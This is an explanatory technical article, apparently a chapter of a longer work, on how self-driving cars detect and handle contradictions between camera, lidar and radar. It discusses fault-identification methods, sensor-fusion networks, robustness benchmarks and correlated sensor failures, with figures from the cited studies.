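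Perception software is less uniform than a set of identical processors. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) adapts the theory to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's camera, lidar and radar modules each produce a list of objects, and a fourth module merges these into a fourth list. The paper defines three kinds of error for each list: a phantom or missing object, a position wrong by more than 2.5 metres, and a wrong class. Each module can also be faulty, which makes 16 possible faults. To find them, 18 tests compare the lists in pairs.

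How many simultaneous faults the tests can identify with certainty depends on how reliable they are:

- **Five**, if a test fails whenever at least one of the lists it compares is wrong.
- **Three**, if a test may also pass when everything it checks is wrong, for example because two classifiers have made the same mistake.
- **None**, if a test may pass whenever there is a fault, so that only a failed test provides information.

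Antonante and colleagues say that tests of the last type are the easiest to build. Their test for phantoms and missing objects compares only the number of objects each sensor detects in the area that both cover. If the camera misses a pedestrian and adds a phantom elsewhere in that area, the counts still match and the test passes.

### Finding the most likely fault

Without a guarantee, software can still look for the most likely explanation. The researchers compared several methods in simulated scenes, such as an overturned truck in the lane and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The simplest method treats both lists as faulty whenever they disagree. A second ranks radar first, followed by the merged list, lidar and camera, and treats the lower-ranked list as faulty. A third looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the failed tests.

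The fourth method uses a factor graph, a model that links each possible fault to the tests it affects. The software learned from 1,320 simulated examples how strongly each test result points to each fault. It then searches for the most likely combination of faults, which takes less than a millisecond.

The table shows the percentage of correct judgements, where each judgement says whether a particular fault is present.

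| Method | All faults | Errors in the lists | Faulty modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Fixed ranking | 92.4 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1 | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Blame both | 84.9 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The factor graph was best overall, but it beat the fixed ranking by only 0.9 percentage points, or 24 of 2,640 judgements (165 test samples with 16 possible faults each). The ranking did better on faulty modules. The high percentages also include every case in which a method correctly found no fault. The factor graph identified only 67 per cent of the faults that occurred, and 85 per cent of the faults it reported were real.

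A fixed ranking fails when the highest-ranked sensor is wrong. A ranking that puts radar first would accept the radar's reading even when it shows a ghost car behind a guard rail. If the Tesla's software gave priority to the camera, as Nassi and colleagues suspect, that may explain why the car braked for a projected image of a pedestrian.

The simple methods were better than the factor graph at detecting that something was wrong. Treating any failed test as a sign of a fault gave the right answer in 89 per cent of the samples. The factor graph was right in only 77 per cent, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore become more cautious whenever any test fails, and use the factor graph to work out which sensor to distrust.

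Antonante and colleagues also simulated a deer crossing the road, which was not in the training data. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera as the faulty sensor. In ten runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. At its average speed of 6.2 metres per second, the car could have stopped in about one second. There were no false alarms, though ten runs are too few to estimate how often they would occur.

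In the run the researchers describe in detail, the alarm briefly stopped as the car approached the deer. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it, so their lists matched and the tests passed. The researchers suggest that the software could remember the deer, since an animal in the road is unlikely to have vanished.

Their probability model for such tests also underestimates shared errors, because it gives each fault an independent chance of making a test fail. If one sensor missing a deer makes the test fail 90 per cent of the time, the model gives the test only a 1 per cent chance of passing when both sensors miss it. The test would actually pass every time, because both sensors would return empty lists, which match.

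Identifying the faulty sensor is still useful after the car has reacted, because it helps developers decide what to improve and investigators reconstruct a crash. Possenti and colleagues point out that software that merges sensor data can hide the effects of a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car then drives well until a second sensor has a problem.

### A cross-check connected to the brakes

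Antonante and colleagues left the car's reaction to a fault for later research. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) connected a cross-check to the emergency brake of a Volkswagen ID.3. Their system compares the object lists of several neural networks that use different sensors.

The system starts by calculating a "Safe Zone" around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. The zone grows with speed and extends in the direction of travel. As a rough guide, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and about 65 metres to stop from 25 metres per second. The system ignores objects outside the zone. This avoids alarms about distant objects and prevents many disagreements that arise only because a lidar has a longer range or a wider view than a camera.

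For objects inside the zone, the system compares class, distance and size. Developers set the permitted differences in advance through a hazard analysis, in which they work out how dangerous each deviation would be. If a difference is too large, the system raises a safety flag. The design then provides for several reactions:

- **Excluding a network:** A voting component leaves out the network that deviates from the majority and merges the remaining lists.
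- **Switching to simpler software:** If a separate monitor finds that the scene is unlike the training data, the car uses a program without neural networks. This program groups lidar points into clusters and looks for simple shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
- **Stopping:** The car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.
- **Calling for help:** An operator in a control centre can view the sensor data, stop the car or steer it remotely.

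The system also records the sensor data whenever it raises a flag, so that developers can use the scene for training.

The researchers tested the cross-check in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. They attached a poster of a car to a box and placed the box in the ID.3's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network recorded a few points but did not assign them to any vehicle class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the system raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop.

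Stopping was right, but the poster was mounted on a real box, which the car would have had to avoid even without the picture. The test therefore shows that the system can detect a disagreement about an object's class, but not that it can recognize and dismiss a phantom. If the camera had detected a pedestrian in a patch of projected light, this system would presumably have stopped the car too. A car without any cross-check would also stop, because it would act on the camera's detection. Stopping at every disagreement helps mainly when one sensor misses an obstacle that the other detects.

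The test also could not demonstrate majority voting, because it used only two networks. If they disagree, neither has a majority, so the voting component has no basis for excluding either one. With two networks, majority voting is the same as the "both" rule. The car applied that rule to the object list, but its braking was closer to the "either" rule, since one network's detection was enough to stop the car.

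Aslam and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and do not report how often the system raised false alarms or missed disagreements. They tested the cross-check and the monitor for unfamiliar scenes separately, and did not test the switch to the simpler software. They plan tests on public roads.

The second monitor uses only the camera. In its test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The training data had not included people in this position, so the monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception network with the recording, the network recognized the person and the monitor no longer flagged the scene. The car's ordinary driving software would then have had to brake for the person.

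### Stopping, slowing down or alerting a driver

Simulations can help estimate which unresolved errors are most dangerous. Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car crossing a junction in front of five other vehicles and calculated how much each kind of false perception changed the odds of a collision. Without inserted errors, about one run in a hundred ended in a crash, and the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.6 metres.

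| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, compared with no inserted error | Reduction in minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | 1.4 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | 1.9 m |
| All positions rotated | 2.5 times | 1.7 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times | 1.6 m |
| Delayed data | 1.8 times | 1.1 m |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 times (not significant) | 1.5 m |

Missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision more than phantoms did. This suggests that a car that cannot resolve a disagreement between its sensors should guard first against having missed something. But phantoms still more than doubled the odds, so ignoring them would also be unsafe.

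The figures do not measure the danger of braking for a phantom, because the researchers describe only crossing traffic, with no car behind that could have hit the braking vehicle. The phantom mainly affected which gap in the traffic the simulated car chose. The effect also depended on where in the line of traffic a vehicle was added or removed. A change in either of the first two positions increased the odds at least fivefold, while a change in the third reduced them to about a quarter.

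An emergency stop gives the best protection if the obstacle is real and close. If the obstacle is a phantom, stopping needlessly endangers the car's passengers and the traffic behind it. The stopped car also becomes an obstacle, which is especially dangerous in a fast lane.

Slowing down is a compromise that also gives the sensors time to collect more evidence. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 52 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, but only 19 metres from 15 metres per second. A car that has already slowed down can therefore wait longer before it has to commit to a full stop.

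The extra measurement can settle whether the car should stop. In the earlier example, the probability of an obstacle was about 5 per cent after the camera had detected it and the radar had not. Suppose that at closer range the radar detects 99 per cent of obstacles, still with 1 per cent false detections. If it now detects the obstacle, the probability rises to 83 per cent and the car should stop. If it detects nothing again, the probability falls to 0.05 per cent. This assumes that the radar's two results are independent, which they would not be if its software filtered out a stationary lorry both times.

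Two more results from Nascimento and colleagues suggest that a car should slow down while it waits for confirmation. Delaying the object list by 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision, while a delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference. Waiting half a second for confirmation could have a similar effect, although it would delay the reaction to only one object rather than the whole list. Errors that could persist for the whole run raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that came and went.

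Alerting a driver is the least disruptive reaction, but it is often too slow. Nascimento and colleagues note that people who supervise automated systems tend to lose vigilance and react late. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 125 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up, understand the situation and take over. In the deer simulation, 7.5 seconds of warning might have been enough, but the car was moving at only 22 kilometres per hour (about 6 metres per second).

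An alert is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a camera drifting out of alignment. A driverless car can't hand control to anyone on board, and a remote operator must first understand the situation from sensor data. The operator can help more easily once the car has stopped, for example by confirming that an apparent truck is a poster and letting the car continue.

### What the safety standards ask

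ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a bent camera mount, can cause an error, such as a wrong position in the object list, which can lead to a failure, such as not braking for a cyclist. Under the standard, developers assess each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. The more serious the hazard, the stricter the requirements for the parts meant to prevent it.

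ISO 21448 covers hazards that can occur even when no part of a system has malfunctioned. Under the standard, developers must look for situations that expose the technology's limits, such as a poster that the camera system misclassifies as a truck. They must reduce the risk from known situations and gather evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental causes to ISO 21448. A car that has just detected a disagreement between sensors may not be able to identify which kind of cause is responsible, so its immediate reaction has to be safe in either case.

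Researchers disagree about how far the standards apply to driverless cars. Aslam and colleagues write that ISO 26262 requires highly automated vehicles to keep operating safely after a component fails. Antonante and colleagues argue that it does not readily apply to fully autonomous vehicles because it focuses more on electronics than on algorithms. In their 2020 paper, they add that it relies on a human driver being present. They also describe the first edition of ISO 21448, published in 2019, as offering only high-level guidance on perception. This leaves manufacturers to choose between the "both" rule, the "either" rule and a vote, and to justify their choice.

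Neural networks make that justification harder. According to Aslam and colleagues, both standards assume that developers can fully specify what a system should do. Nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and light. With a cross-check, developers can set a simpler requirement, for example that a majority of independent networks must confirm every object in the Safe Zone. They can test whether a car meets this requirement, but meeting it shows only that the networks agree.

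## What neural networks that merge sensors do with a contradiction

A cross-check needs two reports to compare, but many perception systems produce only one, because a single neural network merges the camera and lidar data into one list of objects. Such networks usually find more objects than single-sensor detectors. But if the image and the lidar scan contradict each other, the list may not show it.

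### Three places to merge

Engineers can merge raw data (early fusion), a network's internal features (middle fusion) or finished object lists (late fusion). In the billboard example, the camera image suggests a truck at 40 metres, but the lidar scan shows a flat panel at 80 metres and no obstacle at 40.

In early fusion, the software might project every lidar point into the image and give it the colour of the matching pixel. The points on the panel get the truck's colours, so the detector receives a truck-coloured panel at 80 metres. No part of the software estimates distance from the image alone, so the camera's error of placing a truck at 40 metres doesn't arise. But the software also has no separate camera and lidar reports to compare, and the only remaining clue to the illusion is that the panel is flat and a truck should not be. This design also loses objects that only the camera records,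 such as a black car that returns no lidar points, because there are no points to carry their colours.

Middle fusion often uses a grid that shows the surroundings from above, called a bird's-eye view. Mohammed, Ibrahim and Omar (2025), in *FDSNet*, describe a typical way to fill it:

1. A neural network converts the camera image into features, which are lists of numbers describing each small area of the image.
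2. For each area, the network estimates how likely each of several distances is. It places the features at all of these distances along the line of sight, weighted by their probability.
3. The software adds up the features above each patch of ground. This gives a grid with a list of numbers in every cell.
4. The software sorts the lidar points into columns that stand on the same grid, and another network converts the points in each column into features.
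5. The software merges the two grids, and a detection network turns the result into boxes with classes and scores.

The contradiction is easiest to see just before the grids merge. In the cells 40 metres ahead, the camera grid contains strong truck features and the lidar grid contains hardly anything. Both grids cover the same road in the same format, so software could compare them cell by cell.

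The effect of a contradiction depends on how the network merges the sensor data. Suppose each cell contained one number, the evidence for a vehicle, with 0.9 from the camera and 0.1 from the lidar. If the network averages them, the result is 0.5. A distant car that both sensors record faintly, with 0.5 each, has the same average, so the detection network cannot distinguish a contradiction from weak agreement. If the network instead concatenates the numbers, it keeps both side by side. The detection network then receives (0.9, 0.1) in one case and (0.5, 0.5) in the other, and could learn to treat them differently. Real cells contain dozens or hundreds of numbers, so an average may preserve some traces of a conflict, but it is not guaranteed to.

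The lidar grid can also lose evidence before the network merges the sensors' data. In the design by Mohammed and colleagues, the network processes only columns that contain points, so an empty column contributes nothing, whether the laser passed through it or got no echo. Only the first case is evidence against a truck, and the network has to use other cells to tell the two cases apart.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector. The camera's list contains a truck at 40 metres and the lidar's list does not, so the software can apply the checks between finished detections described earlier. But it can also simply merge the lists. Mohammed and colleagues use a weighted average for each place on the grid:

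*D* = (*γ*₁*D*₁ + *γ*₂*D*₂) / (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂)

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two detectors' outputs, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ (gamma) are their confidence values. If the camera detector scores the truck 0.9, the lidar detector scores it 0.1 and both are equally confident, the merged score is again 0.5, and the merged list no longer shows that the detectors disagreed.

Merging sooner is popular because late fusion can miss objects that both sensors detect weakly. If each detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.3 and discards everything below 0.5, neither detector reports the pedestrian. A network that merges features could combine the two weak signals into a detection.

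### Why training for accuracy does not teach a cross-check

Developers train these networks on recorded drives in which people have drawn boxes around the real objects. The training program compares the network's boxes with these, calculates an error called the loss, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The loss rises when a box is missing, extra or in the wrong place. It does not depend on whether the sensors agreed, so training does not teach the network to report a disagreement.

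A network could still learn to resolve contradictions correctly, since this would reduce the loss, but it would need examples, and misleading billboards are rare. The nuScenes dataset has about 28,000 training frames. If ten of them contained a misleading picture, getting all ten wrong would affect only 0.04 per cent of the frames, so training would do little to correct these errors. In almost every frame, the camera estimates distance poorly and the lidar measures it well, so the network can reduce the loss quickly by relying on the lidar.

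Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2024), in *UniBEV*, measured how strong this reliance can become. Their detector merges camera and lidar data in a bird's-eye-view grid. They trained several versions on nuScenes, each with data from both sensors in half of the training steps and from only one sensor in the other half. The versions differed in how often that one sensor was the camera rather than the lidar. The table shows each version's detection score (mAP) after training, with data from both sensors and from only one.

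| Sensor left in the single-sensor steps | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the lidar | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |
| Each equally often | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| Always the camera | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |

The version never trained on images alone scored only 3.0 with the camera alone, although half of its training steps had included images. The same design scored 36.0 after camera-only training. The images therefore contained plenty of usable information, but the first version had learned to use it only as a supplement to the lidar. The network depended much less on the camera, scoring 45.5 with the lidar alone even when it had never been trained that way.

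A network that relies on its lidar may correctly ignore a truck pictured on a billboard, but not because it checked the camera against the lidar. If the lidar records a mirror image of a car behind a shop window, the same network may report a car there, even if the camera image shows that it is a reflection.

### Damaging one input

Researchers test this reliance by damaging a sensor's data and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 27 artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They include snow, sensor noise, fast-moving objects, deformed objects and misaligned sensors. Researchers still use this set, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

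Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors, including three that merge camera and lidar data from nuScenes. The table shows their mAP, averaged over the five levels. The image noise column also averages over three kinds of noise. "Motion error" means the software uses slightly wrong values when it corrects the lidar points for the car's own motion.

| Detector | Undamaged data | Noise in the images | Lidar with a narrower view | Motion error in the lidar data |
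|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUTR3D | 64.2 | 55.9 | 26.3 | 31.9 |
| TransFusion | 66.4 | 64.7 | 24.6 | 9.0 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 64.9 | 27.2 | 27.6 |

Noisy images reduced TransFusion's score by 2.5 per cent and FUTR3D's by 12.9 per cent. But with the motion error, FUTR3D kept half of its score and TransFusion about a seventh. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how much each detector relies on images or lidar points. All three detectors lost far more from the two lidar problems than from image noise. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* similarly reports that detectors that merge the two sensors withstand disrupted images better than disrupted lidar data.

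Adding a second sensor can make a detector less accurate if that sensor is unreliable. On KITTI data, artificial fog in both the images and the point clouds reduced the score of Focals Conv, which merges the two, from 85.9 to 44.6. PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar, fell from 84.4 to 79.5. The two detectors differ in other ways, but five of the six lidar-only detectors tested scored at least 64 in fog, so Focals Conv might have done better without the foggy images. On nuScenes, the merging detectors kept their lead in fog. Dong and colleagues think the bad weather in that dataset had prepared the detectors for fog.

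Misalignment comes closer to a true contradiction, because both sensors' data are intact but don't fit together. The detectors Focals Conv and EPNet attach image features to individual lidar points, much as in early fusion. When Dong and colleagues added calibration errors, Focals Conv's score fell from 85.9 to 43.0 and EPNet's from 82.7 to 35.1. Neither detector has an output that could identify the calibration as the problem.

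*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for BEVFusion. Removing one of the six cameras lowered its mAP on nuScenes from 68.5 to 64.1. Reducing the lidar from 32 beams to one, with all six cameras still working, lowered it to 11.3. That is far below the 41.7 that BEVFormer, a detector that uses only cameras, scored on undamaged nuScenes images in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

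Ding and colleagues also narrowed the lidar's field of view while the cameras still covered the full circle. The last column below gives a rough yardstick, which is the full score of 68.5 multiplied by the share of the circle the lidar covered.

| Lidar's field of view | Share of the circle | BEVFusion's mAP | Same share of 68.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240° | 67% | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| 180° | 50% | 31.0 | 34.3 |
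| 120° | 33% | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| 90° | 25% | 16.4 | 17.1 |

The score fell almost in proportion to the lidar's coverage. The match is only approximate, because mAP doesn't simply count objects and objects aren't spread evenly around a car, but it suggests that BEVFusion detected very little in places that only the cameras covered. A car that relies on such a network therefore keeps much of the vulnerability of a car with only one kind of sensor.

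Training is a large part of the problem. In results that Ding and colleagues cite, training with a restricted view raised BEVFusion's score with a 120-degree lidar from 22.0 to 41.5. The same kind of training did not help TransFusion, whose score fell from 21.2 to 20.3, possibly because it looks for objects in the lidar data first and adds the images afterwards.

Damage to both sensors cost BEVFusion more than the two separate losses added together:

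| Heavy disturbance | Loss of mAP, lidar only | Loss, cameras only | Loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 17.7 |

When only one sensor is affected, the network can partly compensate with data from the other. It cannot do this when both deteriorate, as can happen in real fog or snow.

These tests measure how much a detector depends on each sensor. They don't show how it would decide a case like the billboard, in which both sensors deliver clean data but one of them indicates an object that isn't there. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024) comes closer by testing deliberate attacks, and it showed that disturbing one kind of sensor was enough to mislead fused detectors.

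This is possible partly because features inside a network usually have no fixed maximum. In the single-number example, if an attacker finds an image pattern that raises the camera's value from 0.9 to 3, the average with the lidar's 0.1 rises to 1.55, higher than for a real vehicle to which both sensors assign 0.9. Unless something limits each sensor's influence, an extreme value from one can outweigh a correct value from the other.

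### Training with missing sensors

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which means withholding one sensor's data during part of the training so that the network has to learn what it can from each sensor alone. When Wang and colleagues withheld each sensor equally often, the camera-only score rose from 3.0 to 35.0, and the score with both sensors was also higher than in the versions that always withheld the same one.

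When given only camera images, the network scored slightly lower than the 36.9 achieved by a version that Wang and colleagues had trained only on images. It was also slow, at 1.6 frames per second on an Nvidia V100 graphics card, but the two competing detectors were slower.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of merging the grids. When a sensor is missing, concatenation needs a substitute for its grid, usually zeros, while averaging can use the remaining grid alone. Averaging scored slightly higher, with a mean of 52.3 across the three sensor combinations, compared with 51.9 for concatenation. But averaging is also more likely to erase a contradiction when both sensors work, so a developer who optimizes for missing sensors may make conflicts harder to find.

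Modality dropout lets the same network produce both a camera-only list and a lidar-only list of objects. The network still does not report contradictions, but software could check for them by running the detection step three times, once with both grids and once with each grid alone, and comparing the results. This would take extra computing time and cause many false alarms, because a camera-only score of 35.0 means that the camera list would often lack objects that the lidar list contains.

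### Giving more weight to the better sensor

Modality dropout prepares a network for a sensor that fails completely. But a sensor with a dirty lens or in a snowstorm still delivers some useful data, so several designs give each sensor a weight.

Wang and colleagues' final design learns one weight per sensor for each of the 256 numbers in a grid cell. The lidar's weights add up to 149.9 and the cameras' to 106.1, out of a total of 256. The weights are fixed after training, so the network relies on the cameras as much in fog as at noon. The design's average score was 52.5, barely above that of simple averaging.

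Ding and colleagues let the weights change with the data. Their network separates each sensor's features into a part that both sensors should share, such as an object's position and size, and a part that only one can provide. Three small sub-networks, called experts, then process these features, one handling mainly camera features, one mainly lidar features and one both. Another network, the router, assigns the experts weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of their outputs.

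Ding and colleagues trained this network only on undamaged data, yet it withstood damage better than BEVFusion. Its mAP was 22.8 with a one-beam lidar, compared with BEVFusion's 11.3, and 63.9 with heavy fog in both sensors, compared with 58.9. It also scored slightly higher on undamaged data (69.5 compared with 68.5), and the researchers report no noticeable increase in computation. But 22.8 is only a third of its normal score and well below what cameras alone can achieve.

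Ding and colleagues train the network with a loss that partly penalizes differences between the shared features from the camera and those from the lidar. A large difference during driving could therefore be a warning that the data from the two sensors contradict each other. But they use the difference only for training, and the finished network outputs a list of objects without it.

*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) describes a method for merging camera, lidar and radar data. The method first converts the features from all three sensors into a common format. It then scores each sensor for each small patch of the grid and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. A sensor with missing or degraded data should get a small share. The training loss covers all seven combinations of the three sensors, so the network is also trained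 on each sensor alone.

Paek and Kong tested the method on K-Radar, a collection of drives, some in real fog, rain and snow. The table shows the method's average precision for cars, which, like mAP, has a maximum of 100.

| Available sensors | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3 |
| Damaged camera, lidar and radar | 77.6 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 |
| Camera, damaged lidar and radar | 58.9 |
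| Camera and radar | 52.7 |
| Camera alone | 14.8 |

The network did no worse with a damaged camera than with no camera, and it did better with a damaged lidar than with no lidar. This is a clear improvement on detectors that perform worse when given a bad image. But the small loss from the damaged camera is less impressive because even an intact camera added only 2 points to lidar and radar. Removing the lidar lowered performance by 26.6 points, so this network also depends heavily on one sensor.

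In heavy snow, under a stricter test, the method scored 66.4, compared with 37.0 for an earlier method that merged lidar and radar. The newer method processed 13.5 frames per second with three sensors and 20.5 with two, and needed about 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Paek and Kong can display the shares as a coloured map of which sensor the network relies on in each place. In a snowstorm, for example, most of the map is the colour for radar. An engineer could use the map to notice a failing camera, but it doesn't show where sensors contradict each other, because the network calculates each sensor's score from that sensor's own features and a fixed pattern learned in training, without comparing them with the other sensors' features. A sharp photograph of a truck produces normal camera features, so the camera would keep its usual share. Two sensors can have equal shares whether or not they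 agree.

Unlike a cross-check, the weights in all these designs measure how useful a sensor's data normally are or how good they look at the moment. An illusion can come from perfectly good data, so a weight based on data quality may not reduce the illusion's influence.

### Measuring the disagreement

FDSNet, the network by Mohammed and colleagues, compares the sensors' features by calculating a Feature Disagreement Score for every cell of the bird's-eye-view grid. The score is the average squared distance between each sensor's features and the mean of all the sensors' features in that cell. In the single-number example, 0.9 and 0.1 are each 0.4 away from their mean, which gives a score of 0.16, while two values of 0.5 give a score of 0. Both pairs have a mean of 0.5, so simple averaging would remove the difference that the score preserves.

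FDSNet chooses where to merge by averaging the score over the whole grid and comparing the result with a threshold of 0.5. If the sensors largely agree, it averages their features, which is fast. Otherwise, it switches to late fusion with the weighted average shown earlier.

This average can again hide the contradiction. The grid covers 100 by 100 metres, so a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide takes up 0.2 per cent of it. Suppose the score is 10 in the cells with the supposed truck and 0.3 everywhere else. The overall average is 0.32, so FDSNet treats the sensors as consistent and averages their features. The score in the truck's cells would have to be about 100 to trigger the switch, and even higher for a pedestrian, who takes up far less of the grid.

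Mohammed and colleagues consider this smoothing an advantage because it makes the score less sensitive to local noise while still revealing systematic misalignment. That makes sense for a camera that has shifted on its mount, which affects the whole grid, but smoothing removes the information a cross-check needs to catch a single phantom or a missed pedestrian. Even when FDSNet switches, it merges the separate detections into one list and does not report which objects the sensors disagreed about.

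On nuScenes, *FDSNet* reports an mAP of 75.9 with camera, lidar and radar, compared with 73.2 when the features were always averaged and 74.3 when late fusion was always used. The network processed about 24 frames per second and needed 7.8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The published figures are inconsistent. mAP should equal the average of the scores for the ten object classes, but for camera and radar the class scores average 60.3 while the stated mAP is 47.9. With all three sensors, the figures are 76.5 and 75.9. This 0.6-point gap is more than a third of the 1.6-point gain over late fusion, so the gain is uncertain. The experiments also used ordinary recordings without added corruption, so they do not show whether the switch helps when a sensor is wrong.

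The scores for individual cells could be more useful than their average. Software could raise an alarm when high scores coincide with a possible obstacle in the car's path. This would work only if the sensors' features were comparable. Paek and Kong show that features from camera, lidar and radar differ widely before their method converts them into a common format. Without such a conversion, a high score might mean only that two networks have encoded the same real truck differently.

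## When different sensors agree on something false

A cross-check finds an error only if the sensors disagree. In thick fog, a camera and a lidar may both miss the same stationary car. Their object lists then match, so the check passes and the vehicle drives on. How often this happens depends on how strongly the two sensors' errors are correlated, which cannot be worked out from their separate error rates.

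### The joint failure rate

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent, of obstacles. If they always miss the same obstacles, both miss 1 per cent, and adding the lidar does not reduce the number of obstacles missed.

The correlation *r* is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. If each sensor fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is

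*P*(both) = *p*² + *r* · *p* · (1 − *p*)

The first term is the rate for independent sensors, and the second adds the failures they share. The formula follows from the covariance of the two failures, which *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) defines as *P*(both) minus the product of the separate rates. Dividing the covariance by *p*(1 − *p*) gives *r*.

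With *p* at 1 per cent and *r* at 0.1, both sensors fail in about 0.11 per cent of cases, about eleven times the rate if their failures were independent. Even this small correlation raises the chance that one sensor has failed, given that the other has, from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

The better the sensors are, the more a given correlation matters. The table shows how many joint failures to expect in 100 million cases.

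| Correlation | Each sensor fails in 1% of cases | Each sensor fails in 0.01% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 19,900 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 109,000 | 1,001 |
| 0.6 | 604,000 | 6,000 |

If two sensors fail independently, making each one fail a hundred times less often makes joint failures 10,000 times rarer. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, joint failures become only about 109 times rarer, because nearly all those that remain are due to the correlation.

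### Where correlated errors come from

Weather can correlate two sensors' errors even if the sensors fail independently of each other in any given weather. In a hypothetical example, 2 per cent of the obstacles a car meets are in fog, and the camera and the lidar each miss 25 per cent of obstacles in fog and 0.5 per cent in clear air. Overall, each sensor misses about 1 per cent of obstacles, but both miss 0.127 per cent, thirteen times the rate expected if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.12, and 98 per cent of the joint misses happen in fog. A developer who tested only in clear air would expect both sensors to miss 0.0025 per cent of obstacles, about a fiftieth of the true figure.

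Radar works well in fog, but Possenti and colleagues say rain, snow, dust and dirt can affect all three kinds of sensor. A car on a muddy road, for instance, may get dirt on every sensor during the same trip.

Sensors on one vehicle also share equipment. A drop in a common power supply can switch off several of them at once. An error in a common clock can delay all their data equally, and the DejaVu experiments showed that equally delayed data still match. Calibration errors usually make sensors disagree, but if a camera and a lidar share a roof mount and a knock turns it, both misplace every object in the same direction and the cross-check detects no error.

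According to Possenti and colleagues, software that merges sensor data often assumes that the sensors deteriorate independently. They consider this assumption reasonable when, for example, low sun blinds a camera while a radar continues to measure distance. The assumption can be wrong for software faults, calibration faults and the combinations they call synergistic.

Three of the six synergistic faults in their taxonomy involve two modalities. In one, a camera and a lidar have drifted out of alignment and fog weakens both signals. In another, poor synchronization between camera and radar combines with radar reflections to produce duplicate objects. The symptoms can look like an ordinary cluttered scene, so the software may accept them as real objects, and a monitor designed for single faults may miss them. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit is of limited use for studying such cases because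 it processes each sensor's recordings separately and adds at most one fault to each frame. To simulate fog that affects both the camera and the lidar, a developer would have to schedule it for each sensor.

Detectors can also learn the same mistakes. Developers often train a camera network and a lidar network on the same recorded drives and the same hand-drawn boxes around objects. If the recordings contain no overturned lorries, neither network learns to recognize one. If the people who drew the boxes left out pushchairs, both networks learn to treat pushchairs as background.

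Training the networks on separate data does not remove the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers on small academic datasets and varied the training data, network design and starting values. Even the most different networks had a correlation of nearly 0.6. At that level, if each network is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a second network catches only about 40 per cent of the first one's errors. A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but made the networks less accurate.

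Gottschalk and colleagues lowered the correlation more by varying the inputs than by varying the networks. As a stand-in for different sensors, they showed different flat views of the same three-dimensional digits to as many as five networks. The networks still fell short of the performance that theory predicts for independent networks. The researchers call these inputs toy sensors and describe their experiments as preliminary. Real sensors may do better, because five views of one digit probably have more in common than a photograph and a radar echo.

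Some objects are hard for every sensor to detect. A person in dark clothes lying on the road at night reflects little light to the camera and returns a weak radar echo. The person is only about 30 centimetres high. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them at 50 metres is about 35 centimetres, so the lidar records either one row of points from the person or none.

### Testing each subsystem separately

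Correlation also affects how far a manufacturer must drive to prove that its perception system is safe. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate from German accident figures that people drive at least 250 million kilometres for each death they cause. In the study's most favourable scenario, an automated car must be ten times as safe, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. That allows one fatal perception error per 5 billion kilometres.

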